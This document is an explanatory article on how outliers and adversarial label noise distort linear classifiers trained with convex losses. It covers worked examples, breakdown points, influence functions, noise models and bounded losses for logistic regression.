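# How outliers distort classifiers trained with convex losses, and whether bounded losses prevent it

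## How a few training points can move a classifier's boundary

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from training points, which are examples that already have labels. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or as ordinary mail. Some of these labels are wrong because people make mistakes, and others because some of the users who press "Report Spam" are spammers trying to disrupt the filter, as Talwar (2020) notes in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*. An outlier is a training point that does not follow the pattern of the clean data, because of its label, its position or both. The standard ways of training a simple classifier minimize a convex loss, a penalty with convenient mathematical properties, and under such a loss a handful of outliers can shift the rule so far that it misclassifies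 ordinary inputs. Statisticians have worked on the general problem since the 1960s. The severity depends on what kinds of outliers are possible and on what the clean data look like.

### Linear classifiers and margins

An input is a list of numbers x (for a message, perhaps counts of certain words), and its label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier, also called a halfspace, computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts the sign of the result, where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant called the intercept. The boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. It is a point if x has one number, a straight line if x has two, and a flat surface if x has more. As Bishop explains in *Linear Models for Classification*, the boundary is perpendicular to w, the intercept fixes where it lies, and f(x) divided by the length of w is the distance from x to the boundary, positive on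 one side and negative on the other.

The margin of a single point is z = y f(x). It is positive when the classifier gets the point right and negative when the classifier gets it wrong, and its size grows with the point's distance from the boundary. The margin of a whole dataset, written γ, is the distance between the boundary and the nearest clean point.

### From counting errors to convex losses

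The natural aim of training is to make as few mistakes as possible. If some linear classifier gets every training point right, a computer can find one quickly. *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) writes this task as a linear program, in which the goal is to find weights that give every point a margin of at least 1. But a single wrong label can leave that program without a solution. The learner must then look for the classifier with the fewest errors. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it in reasonable time on large data, and most researchers believe none exists. Balcan and Haghtalab also cite a result by Guruswami and Raghavendra that even when some linear classifier is right on all but a tiny fraction of the data, it is NP-hard to find one that beats coin-tossing by any fixed amount.

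So practitioners minimize something else. They choose a loss φ(z), a penalty on the margin, and look for the w and b that make its total over the training points smallest. The losses that matter here are these (logarithms are natural):

| Loss | φ(z) | Steepness of φ at z | Loss at z = −10 | Loss at z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if z ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0, except at the jump | 1 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 for z < 1, 0 for z > 1 | 11 | 0 |
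| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1/(1 + e^z) | about 10 | about 0.00005 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | e^(−z) | about 22,000 | about 0.00005 |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | twice the distance from z to 1 | 121 | 81 |
| Ramp | min(1, max(0, 1 − z)) | 1 for 0 < z < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 0-1 loss counts errors. Support vector machines (SVMs) use the hinge loss, logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into a strong one, uses the exponential loss. These three losses and the squared loss are all convex, meaning their graphs never bend downward. Because z is a linear function of w and b, a loss that is convex in z is also convex in w and b (*Linear Models II*, University of Toronto). Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David,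 Loker and colleagues, 2012) describes replacing the 0-1 loss with a convex surrogate as the usual practice, because the surrogate can be minimized in polynomial time.

The hinge loss is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the 0-1 loss is 1, so the total hinge loss is at least the number of mistakes. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) relies on this fact to conclude that the error rate must be low when the hinge loss is low enough. But a large hinge loss doesn't imply a high error rate, because it can come from a single enormous mistake as well as from many small ones.

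The column for z = −10 shows the drawback of convexity. If the graph of a convex loss slopes downward anywhere, it must slope downward at least as steeply everywhere further left, so the penalty grows without limit as mistakes get worse. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss*, attribute the outlier sensitivity of hinge and squared loss to this unbounded growth. The 0-1 and ramp losses are bounded but not convex.

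### The pull of a single point

The total loss is smallest where its gradient (the list of its slopes with respect to each weight) is zero. Each training point contributes φ′(z)·y·x to the gradient, where φ′ is the slope of φ. One can picture each point pulling on w with force |φ′(z)|·‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin, and on the intercept with force |φ′(z)|. Training stops where all the pulls cancel.

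The hinge loss has a slope of magnitude 1 wherever z is below 1, so a misclassified point at distance 1 from the origin pulls on w with force 1, and one at distance 100 pulls with force 100. The logistic loss behaves almost the same way, since its steepness approaches 1 as z falls. Squared and exponential loss get steeper as the mistake gets worse, so the pull grows faster than the distance. The ramp loss is flat for negative z, so misclassified points exert no pull.

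The clean points that counteract an outlier are those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. A clean point far from the boundary on the correct side has a large positive margin, where the hinge loss is flat, so distance does not give it the influence it gives an outlier.

Several outliers have a stronger combined effect when their vectors y·x point in similar directions, where x is the input and y its label. Talwar measures this effect by the length of the longest sum of these vectors over any subset of the outliers. If every input lies within distance 1 of the origin, m outliers can produce a sum of length at most m, which they reach when they all have the same label and lie at the same point at distance 1. Outliers whose vectors point in different directions partly cancel.

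### Twenty-one points on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, so that f(x) = wx + b with one slope w, and the training set has ten positive points at x = +1 and ten negative points at x = −1. A boundary at x = 0 suits these points. Now suppose there is also one negative point at x = L, where L > 1. Statisticians call this a bad leverage point because it is far from the other points and on the wrong side of the boundary for its label.

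The total hinge loss is

10·max(0, 1 − w − b) + 10·max(0, 1 − w + b) + max(0, 1 + wL + b).

Fix a slope w between 0 and 1 and look for the best intercept. As long as b stays between −(1 − w) and 1 − w, the twenty clean points together cost 20(1 − w), because any shift in b that helps the positives hurts the negatives equally. The far point gets cheaper as b falls. So b should go to the bottom of that range, b = w − 1, and no further, since beyond it each unit saved on the far point costs ten on the positives. With this intercept the far point costs w(L + 1), and the total is

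20(1 − w) + w(L + 1) = 20 + w(L − 19).

This is linear in w, so its minimum over the range is at w = 0 or w = 1. Slopes outside the range do worse, because a negative slope gives a loss above 20 on the clean points alone and a slope above 1 only increases the far point's loss. For L below 19, the best fit is w = 1, b = 0, which puts the boundary at 0 and every clean point on the correct side. For L above 19, the best fit is w = 0, b = −1, so f(x) is −1 everywhere. The far point, one of 21, has made the classifier predict "negative" for every input and get all ten positives wrong.

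At L = 20, the sensible fit f(x) = x misclassifies one point and has a total hinge loss of 21. The constant fit f(x) = −1 misclassifies ten points but has a total hinge loss of 20, two for each positive, so training selects the constant fit.

The number 19 is the total upward pull of the clean points on w. When w is between 0 and 1 and the intercept is at its best value, the ten positives pull both w and the intercept upward with a force of 10. The far point pulls the intercept downward with a force of 1, so the negatives must pull it downward with the remaining 9. They can do so because they sit exactly at the corner of the hinge, z = 1, where any value between 0 and 1 is a valid steepness for the loss. The negatives also pull w upward with a force of 9, which brings the clean points' total to 19, against the far point's downward pull of L.

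Adding clean data does not remove the weakness. With n points on each side instead of ten, the total becomes 2n + w(L + 1 − 2n), and the fit collapses once L exceeds 2n − 1. A thousand points on each side can therefore withstand a single bad point only out to 1,999. A larger clean sample increases the distance required, but one bad point is still enough. This matters for the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can make an estimate useless. Rescaling the axis so that every point lies within distance 1 of the origin moves the point at L to 1 and gives the clean data a margin of γ = 1/L. In those units, with ten points on each side, the collapse begins when the margin drops below 1/19, at a corruption rate of 1/21. The margin and corruption rate are about equal at this threshold, and the same holds for larger n.

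The calculation leaves out regularization, the penalty of ½‖w‖² that an SVM adds to C times the total loss, where C is a constant the user chooses. Including it makes the result slightly worse here, because it favours flatter fits and the far point was already flattening the fit. The best slope becomes C(19 − L), clipped to the range 0 to 1, and the positives stay on the right side only while the slope is above one half. With C = 1, the fit fails from L = 18.5 onward.

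The hinge loss is not the most fragile choice for these points. Under squared loss, for L below 21, the boundary moves to (L + 1)/(21 − L), which passes the positives at +1 when L exceeds 10. Logistic regression starts to misclassify them at an L of about 10.9. At that threshold, the positives have z = 0, where the slope of the logistic loss is half its maximum. The slope is somewhat less than that at the negatives and 84 percent of its maximum at the mislabelled point. These thresholds are specific to this set of points and do not rank the losses in general.

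### A far point with the right label

If we relabel the point at L as positive, its label is correct, because it lies to the right of 0 with the other positives. Only its distance is unusual. Any fit that gives the twenty original points zero hinge loss also gives the new point zero hinge loss, so adding it doesn't change the set of best fits. Under logistic loss, a point at L = 20 has a pull of about 0.00000004 on the fit f(x) = x.

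Squared loss is different, because it rises again for z above 1. The fit f(x) = x gives the far point z = 20 and a loss of 19² = 361, though the prediction is right. Since y is always +1 or −1, (1 − z)² equals (y − f(x))², and minimizing it is ordinary least-squares regression on the labels. The regression formulas give a slope of (L + 21)/(L² + 21) and an intercept of −(L − 1)/(L² + 21). The boundary, where f(x) = 0, therefore moves from 0 to

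(L − 1)/(L + 21).

At L = 20 the boundary is at 19/41, or about 0.46. The slope has dropped from 1 to about 0.1, and the total loss from 361 to about 17. The ten positives at +1 are still classified correctly, though f(1) is barely above zero. A new positive at 0.4 would be classified as negative, whereas the old boundary at 0 would have classified it correctly. Lecture slides from UC San Diego describe the effect as the model moving its boundary to avoid being "too correct". Yang and colleagues likewise criticise least squares for penalising samples the classifier already gets right.

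In this case, the boundary approaches +1 as L grows but never passes it, so the ten positives are still classified correctly. A mislabelled point at a moderate distance does more damage than a correctly labelled one at any distance.

### What an adversary can change

Learning theorists use models of corruption to describe how a point like the negative one at 20 could get into the training data. Each model specifies what can go wrong and at what rate η. These models don't cover adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody alters after training to fool a finished classifier. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) treats those separately, as evasion attacks.

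**Random classification noise** has no real adversary. Each label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half, and positions stay the same. The failure in the 21-point example can still occur, but only if the clean data include a positive at 20 and its label happens to flip. This noise would do little harm to a learner that could minimize the number of errors directly. A classifier with true error rate e disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η + (1 − 2η)e, which increases with e, so the best classifier on clean data is still the best on noisy data. Diochnos bases the positive results for random noise on this preserved ordering. A convex loss does not preserve it, because it also weights mistakes by their distance from the boundary. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that many efficient learning algorithms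 can be adapted to cope with random noise at any rate clearly below one half, so a failure under random noise reflects the method more than the data.

Under **adversarial label noise**, an adversary inspects the data, picks a fraction η of the points and flips their labels, but cannot move any point. To attack the hinge loss, the adversary would flip the labels of the most distant points in the clean data. If the clean data are compact, there may be no point as far out as 20.

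An adversary that can choose which points to corrupt has an advantage even against a learner that minimizes the number of training errors. Diochnos gives an example with simple yes-or-no rules on strings of bits. The adversary picks a region containing a share ε of all inputs and flips slightly more than half of the labels inside it. The majority label there is now wrong, so the rule with the fewest training errors is wrong on the whole region. Altering little more than ε/2 of all labels therefore causes an error of ε. Diochnos shows that the adversary loses this advantage if chance decides which labels it may alter, and that minimizing training errors then needs no more data than under random noise. This weaker setting is confusingly called "malicious classification noise", even though the adversary never changes the points' positions.

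Under **malicious noise** proper, the adversary chooses the positions of the corrupted points as well as their labels. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) uses a definition in which the learner asks for training points one at a time. With probability 1 − η it receives a clean point, and with probability η the adversary may return any input with any label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm's current state and full history. It can therefore choose L, and unless something confines the inputs to a bounded region, one corrupted point is enough to ruin an unregularized hinge fit.

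Nasty noise is similar to malicious noise, except that the adversary sees the entire clean sample before deciding which points to replace. Blanc and colleagues compared the two for polynomial-time algorithms. If the learner must cope with every possible distribution of inputs, the two models are essentially equivalent. If the distribution is fixed in advance, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any given factor, there are learning problems where the tolerable rate of malicious noise exceeds the tolerable rate of nasty noise by that factor. A guarantee against malicious noise on Gaussian data, for example, therefore does not automatically cover an adversary who sees the sample first.

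Malicious noise also limits a learner's accuracy regardless of the loss it uses. Kearns and Li proved this, and Diochnos gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the clean data contain only two inputs, u in 90 percent of cases and v in 10 percent, and that two candidate rules agree on u and disagree on v. Whenever the adversary controls an example, it returns v with the wrong label. If η is 1/11, a correctly labelled v arrives with probability (10/11)·(1/10) = 1/11, and a wrongly labelled v also arrives with probability 1/11. The learner therefore sees the same distribution of examples whichever rule is true. It can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of 10 percent, regardless of how much data or computation it uses. In general, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε).

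That limit makes no assumptions about the clean data, so the adversary can use a distribution concentrated on two inputs. Shen concludes that a learner can withstand a fixed rate of malicious noise while its error shrinks toward zero only if the clean points meet extra conditions. Shen assumes a margin γ around the true boundary and a distribution that does not leave the clean points too isolated from one another.

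## 1964 to 2003: The breakdown point and the failure of logistic regression

Robust statistics began with a simpler task than classification, estimating the centre of a list of numbers when some of them are wrong. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber modelled such data as a mixture. A share 1 − η of the numbers comes from F, the distribution of interest, and a share η comes from H, which can be any distribution. This contamination model is close to malicious noise, except that H cannot depend on the sample or on the state of the learning algorithm.

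If F has mean μ and H has mean h, the mixture has mean (1 − η)μ + ηh, so for any η above zero, a large enough h moves the mean as far as one likes. The median depends only on how much of the data lies on each side of it, so no choice of H can move it to infinity while η is below one half. For example, if F is the standard normal distribution and H puts a tenth of the data far to the right, the median moves from 0 to 0.14, the point with 55.6 percent of F below it, and stays there however far out the bad data go.

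### The influence function

Frank Hampel's influence function, which he published in 1974, measures the effect of a very small amount of contamination. Let T(F) be the estimate when the data follow F, and let F_η be the mixture in which a share η of the data sits at a single point x. Then

IF(x) = the limit of (T(F_η) − T(F)) / η as η shrinks to 0.

For small η, the estimate moves by about η·IF(x), so *Robust Inference with Binary Data* (Victoria-Feser, 2002) describes the influence function as a first-order approximation to the bias. For the mean, IF(x) is x − μ, which is unbounded. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it is 1.25 for every positive x and −1.25 for every negative x. With η = 0.1 and a positive x, the approximation gives a shift in the median of 0.125, close to the exact 0.14.

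For logistic regression, the influence function is the point's pull on the fit, y·x/(1 + e^z), multiplied by a matrix that depends on the clean data. (Here x has an extra entry of 1 for the intercept.) The factor 1/(1 + e^z) lies between 0 and 1, so a flipped label at a given position has a limited effect. But Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll conclude in *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models* that the influence is unbounded, because x has no limit.

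The effect depends on which way the point moves. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) plots the influence of a negative point in a model with two features, both with positive slopes. As with the correctly labelled point at 20, the influence fades to zero as both features go to minus infinity, where a negative label is correct. But a point that moves away along the boundary keeps z = 0 and a factor of one half, so its pull grows without limit, whichever label it has. A far-out point with the right label is therefore harmless only if it is also far from the boundary.

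### The breakdown point

The influence function describes infinitesimal contamination, so it doesn't show how much bad data an estimator can take before it becomes useless. Hampel introduced the breakdown point to measure this in his 1968 dissertation, and David Donoho and Huber published a version for finite samples in 1983. In a sample of n observations, their breakdown point is the smallest fraction of observations that can move the estimate arbitrarily far when replaced with arbitrary values. It is 1/n for the mean and about 1/2 for the median.

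An estimator of a centre is equivariant if adding a constant to all the data adds the same constant to the estimate. Any reasonable estimator in this sense has a breakdown point of at most one half. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, show why with the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ. An adversary could have produced it by corrupting half of a sample centred near 1.5, or half of the same sample shifted by λ. An equivariant estimator must give estimates exactly λ apart for the two clean samples, so as λ grows, its single estimate for the corrupted sample must be far from at least one of them.

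### Labels that can only be plus or minus one

In linear regression, which predicts a number, a single outlier can make the least-squares slopes arbitrarily large. Statisticians hoped to use the same definition of breakdown for logistic regression, but it gives odd results there. The labels can only be +1 or −1, so an adversary cannot choose an enormous one, and the fitted slopes can become infinite for a reason that has little to do with outliers.

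Logistic regression fits w and b by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the total logistic loss. If some boundary has every training point on its correct side, doubling w and b keeps the boundary in place but doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite fit is best. This happens with the ten positives at +1 and ten negatives at −1 in the earlier example, where logistic regression has a finite solution only once the dataset includes the mislabelled point. A finite solution exists exactly when the two classes overlap, meaning that every boundary leaves at least one point strictly on the wrong side.

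Andreas Christmann used this fact in 1994 to show that the replacement breakdown point does not distinguish robust estimators of the logistic model from non-robust ones. If an adversary replaces just enough points to remove the overlap, the fit goes to infinity. The number of replacements needed depends only on the sample, so it is the same for every sensible estimator, and it can be very small. In *Measuring overlap in logistic regression*, Christmann and Rousseeuw (1999) developed an algorithm to compute how many points must be removed to destroy the overlap. They found 3 of 39 in a dataset on the narrowing of blood vessels in the fingers, 6 of 150 in one on participation in the US food stamp program, and 5 of 189 in one on birth weights. The haemophilia data, on 52 women, already had no overlap.

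An infinite fit of this kind can still classify well. If the adversary removes the overlap by replacing a few mislabelled points with typical ones, the boundary may well improve. Classes with a small overlap can also be hard to tell apart. Every linear classifier gets at least 47 of the 189 births wrong, although removing 5 of them is enough to leave the logistic fit without a finite solution.

Robust estimators can run into this difficulty when they downweight outliers. Künsch and colleagues fitted the blood-vessel data, in which two observations, numbers 4 and 18, dominate the maximum likelihood fit. That fit gave slopes of 5.22 for the logarithm of air volume and 4.63 for the logarithm of breathing rate. One of their robust fits gave the two observations weights of 0.25 and 0.29. The slopes rose to 9.98 and 8.85, and their standard errors more than doubled. A harsher version gave both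 observations zero weight and had computational trouble because the remaining points were almost separable. Künsch and colleagues concluded that with such data a robust method is mainly useful for identifying the suspect observations.

### Why added outliers cannot make the fit explode

To avoid the problem with replacement, Künsch and colleagues proposed adding outliers to a sample and leaving the original points in place. In the 1989 version of their paper, they said that extreme added outliers could also send the maximum-likelihood fit to infinity. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved this false in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*. If the classes overlap in the original sample, then for any number m of added outliers, the length of the fitted vector (w, b) has an upper limit that holds wherever the outliers lie and whatever their labels.

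The proof compares any candidate fit with the trivial one, w = 0 and b = 0. The trivial fit gives every point a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, so its total loss on n original points and m outliers is (n + m) log 2, and the best fit's total can't be higher.

Now take a fit of length 1. Because the original classes overlap, it misclassifies at least one original point. The size of its worst mistake varies continuously with the direction of (w, b), and the directions form a closed and bounded set, so there is a smallest worst mistake, δ, and it is greater than zero. A fit of length R in any direction therefore gives some original point a margin of −Rδ or lower. The logistic loss at that margin is more than Rδ. If Rδ exceeds (n + m) log 2, this one original point already costs more than the trivial fit costs in total. The length of the best fit is therefore below

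(n + m) log 2 / δ.

This bound does not depend on the positions of the outliers. Croux and colleagues call the property explosion robustness and set the explosion breakdown point to 1, its highest possible value. Penalizing the size of the weights has a similar effect. Dong and Guo (2020) proved in *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression* that penalized logistic fits always stay bounded.

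### How added outliers make the slopes vanish

Outliers can also make the fit fail by shrinking the slopes, w, to 0. Logistic regression then gives every input the same probability of being positive, equal to the share of positives in the contaminated training set. Croux and colleagues call this implosion. They define the breakdown point for logistic regression as the smallest share of added points that can make the slopes either explode or implode.

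Let p − 1 be the number of features, so that the model has p parameters including the intercept. Croux and colleagues proved that 2(p − 1) added outliers are always enough to bring the length of w as close to zero as the adversary likes. The breakdown point is therefore at most

2(p − 1) / (n + 2(p − 1)),

which goes to zero as n increases.

The adversary places two outliers at distance A along the axis of each feature, at the same position but with opposite labels. Every classifier gets one of the pair wrong unless its boundary passes exactly through them, which is where their combined loss is smallest. If A is large enough, any fit whose w is longer than a small target length has a higher total loss than the trivial fit, w = 0, so the best fit must have a w shorter than the target. If the boundary of such a longer fit is far from one of the pairs, it badly misclassifies a member of that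 pair, whose loss alone exceeds the trivial fit's total. Otherwise the boundary passes close to every pair. A boundary that is close to distant points on every axis must be far from the original data, so all the original points lie on the same side of it. Since they include both labels, at least one is badly misclassified, and its loss also exceeds the trivial fit's total.

For 1,000 points with 10 features, the theorem requires 20 outliers, which is just under 2 percent of the enlarged dataset of 1,020. The trivial fit costs 1,020 × log 2, or about 707. Suppose the original points lie within distance 5 of the origin and the adversary wants w to be shorter than 0.1. A boundary more than 7,070 from a pair then gives one of its members a loss above 707, since 0.1 × 7,070 = 707. The distance that the proof prescribes is

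A = √10 × (2 × 7,070 + 5), or about 44,700.

Twenty outliers would also suffice against a million points, or 0.002 percent of the data, although the prescribed distance would be about a thousand times larger. Adding clean data only increases this distance, as it did for the hinge loss.

The distances in the proof are deliberately larger than necessary. Much closer outliers can do serious damage, especially bad leverage points, which Croux and colleagues identify as the most dangerous kind. Implosion is harder to notice than explosion, because the standard errors that statistical software reports grow when the fit explodes but not when the slopes shrink to zero.

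An analyst may then discard a useful feature. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) gives a single-feature example where adding 5 and then 10 outliers to one class shrinks the logistic slope towards zero. It then adds 999 irrelevant features and fits the model with the LASSO, a penalty that sets small slopes to exactly zero. If outliers have already shrunk a relevant feature's slope, the penalty can remove that feature from the model.

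### Deleting points that are far out

Croux and colleagues also describe a simple remedy they call weighted maximum likelihood. It removes points whose positions are outliers, then fits an ordinary logistic regression to the rest.

The Mahalanobis distance is the usual measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a dataset, in standard deviations and allowing for correlations between the features. But it relies on the mean and the covariance matrix (the table of variances and correlations), and outliers distort both. A group of outliers can stretch the covariance matrix so much that none of them looks unusual. The remedy therefore uses the minimum covariance determinant, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1985. This method searches for the most compact three quarters of the points, meaning those whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and computes the mean and covariance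 from those points alone. Any point whose squared distance from this centre exceeds the 97.5 percent quantile of a chi-squared distribution with p − 1 degrees of freedom gets weight 0, and all others get weight 1. With two features, the cutoff is a distance of about 2.7.

Croux and colleagues tried both estimators on the 39 observations of the blood-vessel data, where the outcome is whether the vessels constricted after the subject breathed in. They added one positive point at (s, s) and varied s. For large positive s the label was correct, and the maximum-likelihood fit hardly changed. As s went to large negative values, the point became a bad leverage point, both slopes shrank towards zero, and the share of correctly classified observations fell to nearly 50 percent, about the same as random guessing. The weighted estimator gave the added point zero weight at either extreme. The point affected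 this estimator only when it was close to the original data and looked like an ordinary observation.

Croux and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect of several outliers. They generated 1,000 samples of 100 points with two features, both with a true slope of 0.1414, and then added 11 bad leverage points to each sample. The features of these added points had ten times the variance of the clean points' features, and their labels were the reverse of what the model had generated. The table shows accuracy on the original points only.

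| | Maximum likelihood, clean | Weighted, clean | Maximum likelihood, 11 outliers | Weighted, 11 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first slope (true value 0.1414) | 0.145 | 0.147 | 0.023 | 0.136 |
| Mean squared error of first slope | 0.0055 | 0.0103 | 0.0169 | 0.0083 |
| Correctly classified | 63.8% | 63.4% | 59.4% | 63.5% |

The outliers shrank the average slope by more than four fifths in the maximum-likelihood fit and hardly at all in the weighted fit. On clean data, the two methods were almost equally accurate, and Croux and colleagues describe them as almost equivalent, but the weighted estimator's mean squared error for the slopes was nearly twice as large. Clean points far from the rest carry much of the information about a slope, and the weighted method deletes them along with the outliers.

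The method also ignores the labels, so a mislabelled point inside the cloud keeps its full weight. In Victoria-Feser's simulations, flipping 1 percent of the labels biased the maximum-likelihood fit in some settings. Victoria-Feser's preferred estimator gives less weight to points with surprising labels or unusual positions, and it withstood at least 3 percent of either kind of contamination. Another option is to bound the loss, as Ana Bianco and Víctor Yohai proposed for logistic regression in 1996. Christmann and Rousseeuw also point out that deleting points can remove all the overlap between the classes, in which case the robust fit does not exist.

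### Bounded fits that misclassify

Explosion and implosion both refer to the length of w. A classifier's predictions depend on where its boundary lies, and changing the length of w doesn't move the boundary if b changes in proportion. Dividing both w and b by 1,000 shrinks the slopes nearly to zero but changes no predicted class. In the simulation above, the slopes shrank by over 80 percent, while accuracy fell by only about four percentage points. Such a fit is useless for estimating probabilities but still works as a classifier, though less accurately than before.

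The opposite case is more serious because a fit with moderate slopes can still misclassify an entire class. With the twenty-one points on a line, logistic regression misclassifies all ten positives once the mislabelled point is beyond about 10.9, but the slope stays positive until that point reaches 21. The positives are misclassified because the ratio of the intercept to the slope puts the boundary in the wrong place.

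With two or more features, the boundary can also rotate. Croux and colleagues split w into its length and its direction and set the direction aside, because a direction has no extreme value and so can never break down. Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, argue that direction is what matters for classification. They drew 100 points for each class from normal distributions centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The best boundary for these distributions is the vertical line through the origin, which has an error rate of about 16 percent. They then replaced one positive point with an outlier near (−240, 0). The boundaries of logistic regression, the SVM and AdaBoost all turned almost perpendicular to the best one, and their error rates rose to about 45 percent. The length of w stayed bounded for all three methods, so none of them had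 broken down by Donoho and Huber's definition.

Their alternative, the angular breakdown point, is the smallest fraction of replaced points that can turn the fitted w at least 90 degrees away from the ideal one, w₀. A fit with w = 0 also counts as broken down. They proved that the angular breakdown point is 1/n for the hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses, and for any continuous decreasing loss that grows without limit as mistakes get worse and falls to zero for large positive margins.

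A single outlier is enough because the adversary can choose its direction. The adversary places a positive point at −c·w₀, directly behind the ideal boundary, and increases c. Any fixed fit whose w is within 90 degrees of w₀ gives this point an ever larger loss, so training must eventually move to a fit whose w points elsewhere or is zero. One outlier rules out half of all directions this way, while the pairs in Croux and colleagues' construction rule out all of them, so their construction needs more points and has a stronger effect on w.

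The result does not extend to bounded losses. Zhao and colleagues show that if the loss never exceeds C, the adversary needs at least ng/(4C) outliers. Here g is less than the gap in average loss between the best fit overall and the best fit that points at least 90 degrees away from it. This guarantee applies to the fit with the lowest total loss, which a computer may fail to find because a bounded loss is not convex.

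The angular measure is also incomplete, because it leaves out the intercept. In the example on a line, a mislabelled point at 15 causes no angular breakdown under logistic loss, but the classifier still misclassifies all ten positives.

### Estimators that never break down

A high breakdown point can also be worthless. Davies and Gather show that in logistic regression an estimator can reach the maximum breakdown point of 1 by ignoring the data. For example, corrupting the data cannot change the output of a rule that always returns w = 0 and b = 0.

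For the centre of a list of numbers, equivariance excludes such rules, because a constant estimate does not shift when the data shift. In logistic regression, equivariance means that swapping the two labels should reverse the signs of w and b, and changing the units or origin of the features should change w and b to match. The all-zero estimate satisfies both requirements. Davies and Gather therefore conclude that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among equivariant estimators, and only for quantities, such as a centre, for which equivariance limits the breakdown point.

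They also give a less trivial example, an estimator that minimizes the squared difference between the label (coded as 0 or 1) and the predicted probability, plus a small multiple of f(x)² to prevent explosion. If no k + 1 of the original points lie in a common hyperplane, where k is the number of features, this estimator stays bounded as long as k + 1 original points remain, and its breakdown point is 1 − k/n. With 1,000 points and 10 features, that is 99 percent. If an adversary made up 98 percent of the points, the estimate would still be finite, though nobody would expect the classifier to be accurate.

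Croux and colleagues count vanishing slopes as breakdown, so their definition excludes the all-zero rule. It still allows a rule that always returns the same nonzero w, which violates the label symmetry but has slopes that neither explode nor vanish.

### How much corruption causes a given shift

Part of the trouble is that the definition of breakdown requires an arbitrarily large error, while an estimate can become useless at a finite one. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) therefore lets the analyst choose a number t, and defines the threshold breakdown point as the smallest fraction of observations that an adversary must change to move the estimate by at least t. As t goes to infinity, this becomes the breakdown point of Donoho and Huber. The paper also defines the reverse quantity, the m-sensitivity, which is the largest shift that an adversary can cause by changing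 m observations.

The median of the eleven integers from 0 to 10 is 5. An adversary who replaces the m smallest with huge values moves the median to 5 + m, as long as m is at most 5. Moving it by 3 therefore takes 3 of the 11 observations, or 27 percent, while making it arbitrarily large takes 6, or 55 percent. Replacing a single observation can move the mean by any amount.

For estimates of a centre that minimize a convex loss, Ke and Avella Medina derive an exact formula for the number of outliers an adversary needs to raise the estimate by t. At the raised value, the remaining observations exert a net pull back towards the old one. The adversary needs just enough outliers for their maximum combined pull to balance it, and that maximum is finite only if the slope of the loss is bounded. The number needed depends on the data. In their simulations with a related estimator that also estimates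 the spread, samples with more extreme values tended to have lower threshold breakdown points, a difference that the classical breakdown point does not reflect.

They apply the same idea to decisions based on estimates. In a trial of calcium supplements and blood pressure with 21 men, the original data show no significant effect. With Huber's loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out, changing one observation is enough to reverse that conclusion at the 5 percent level but not at the 0.1 percent level.

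Ke and Avella Medina prove results for single numbers, such as a centre, a spread or a test statistic, and leave regression and other problems with several parameters to future work. A version for classifiers would have to define what counts as a shift. The length of w and its angle both fail as measures in the examples above, so the natural candidate is the error rate on clean points.

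## 1996 to 2012: Bounded losses and how they are trained

A bounded loss limits the damage a single outlier can do, but no convex loss is bounded unless it is constant. Once a convex loss starts to rise in one direction, it keeps rising at least as steeply, so it eventually exceeds any limit.

Convex models became popular in the 1990s because they were easy to train and analyse (Collobert, Sinz and colleagues, 2006, *Trading Convexity for Scalability*). Bounded losses are not convex, so researchers who wanted to use them had to give up some of that ease.

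### Losses that level off

Bianco and Yohai (1996) bounded the logistic loss by passing it through a second function. This function maps a point's logistic loss ℓ to ℓ − ℓ²/(2k) if ℓ ≤ k and to k/2 otherwise, where k is a constant that the user chooses. They also added a correction term that depends on the predicted probability, because without it the fitted probabilities would be biased even on clean data.

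This loss is so flat for badly misclassified points that the fitted w can grow without limit even when the classes overlap. The loss on each of those points stays at almost exactly k/2 however long w becomes, while the loss on correctly classified points keeps falling slightly. Croux and Haesbroeck (2003), in *Implementing the Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression*, showed that one can choose the loss so that the robust fit exists exactly when the maximum-likelihood fit does. Their version rises with slope e^(−√ℓ) once ℓ passes a small constant, so it approaches its limit slowly. Shortening a very long w then lowers the loss on the misclassified points by more than it raises the loss on the others, which keeps the best fit finite.

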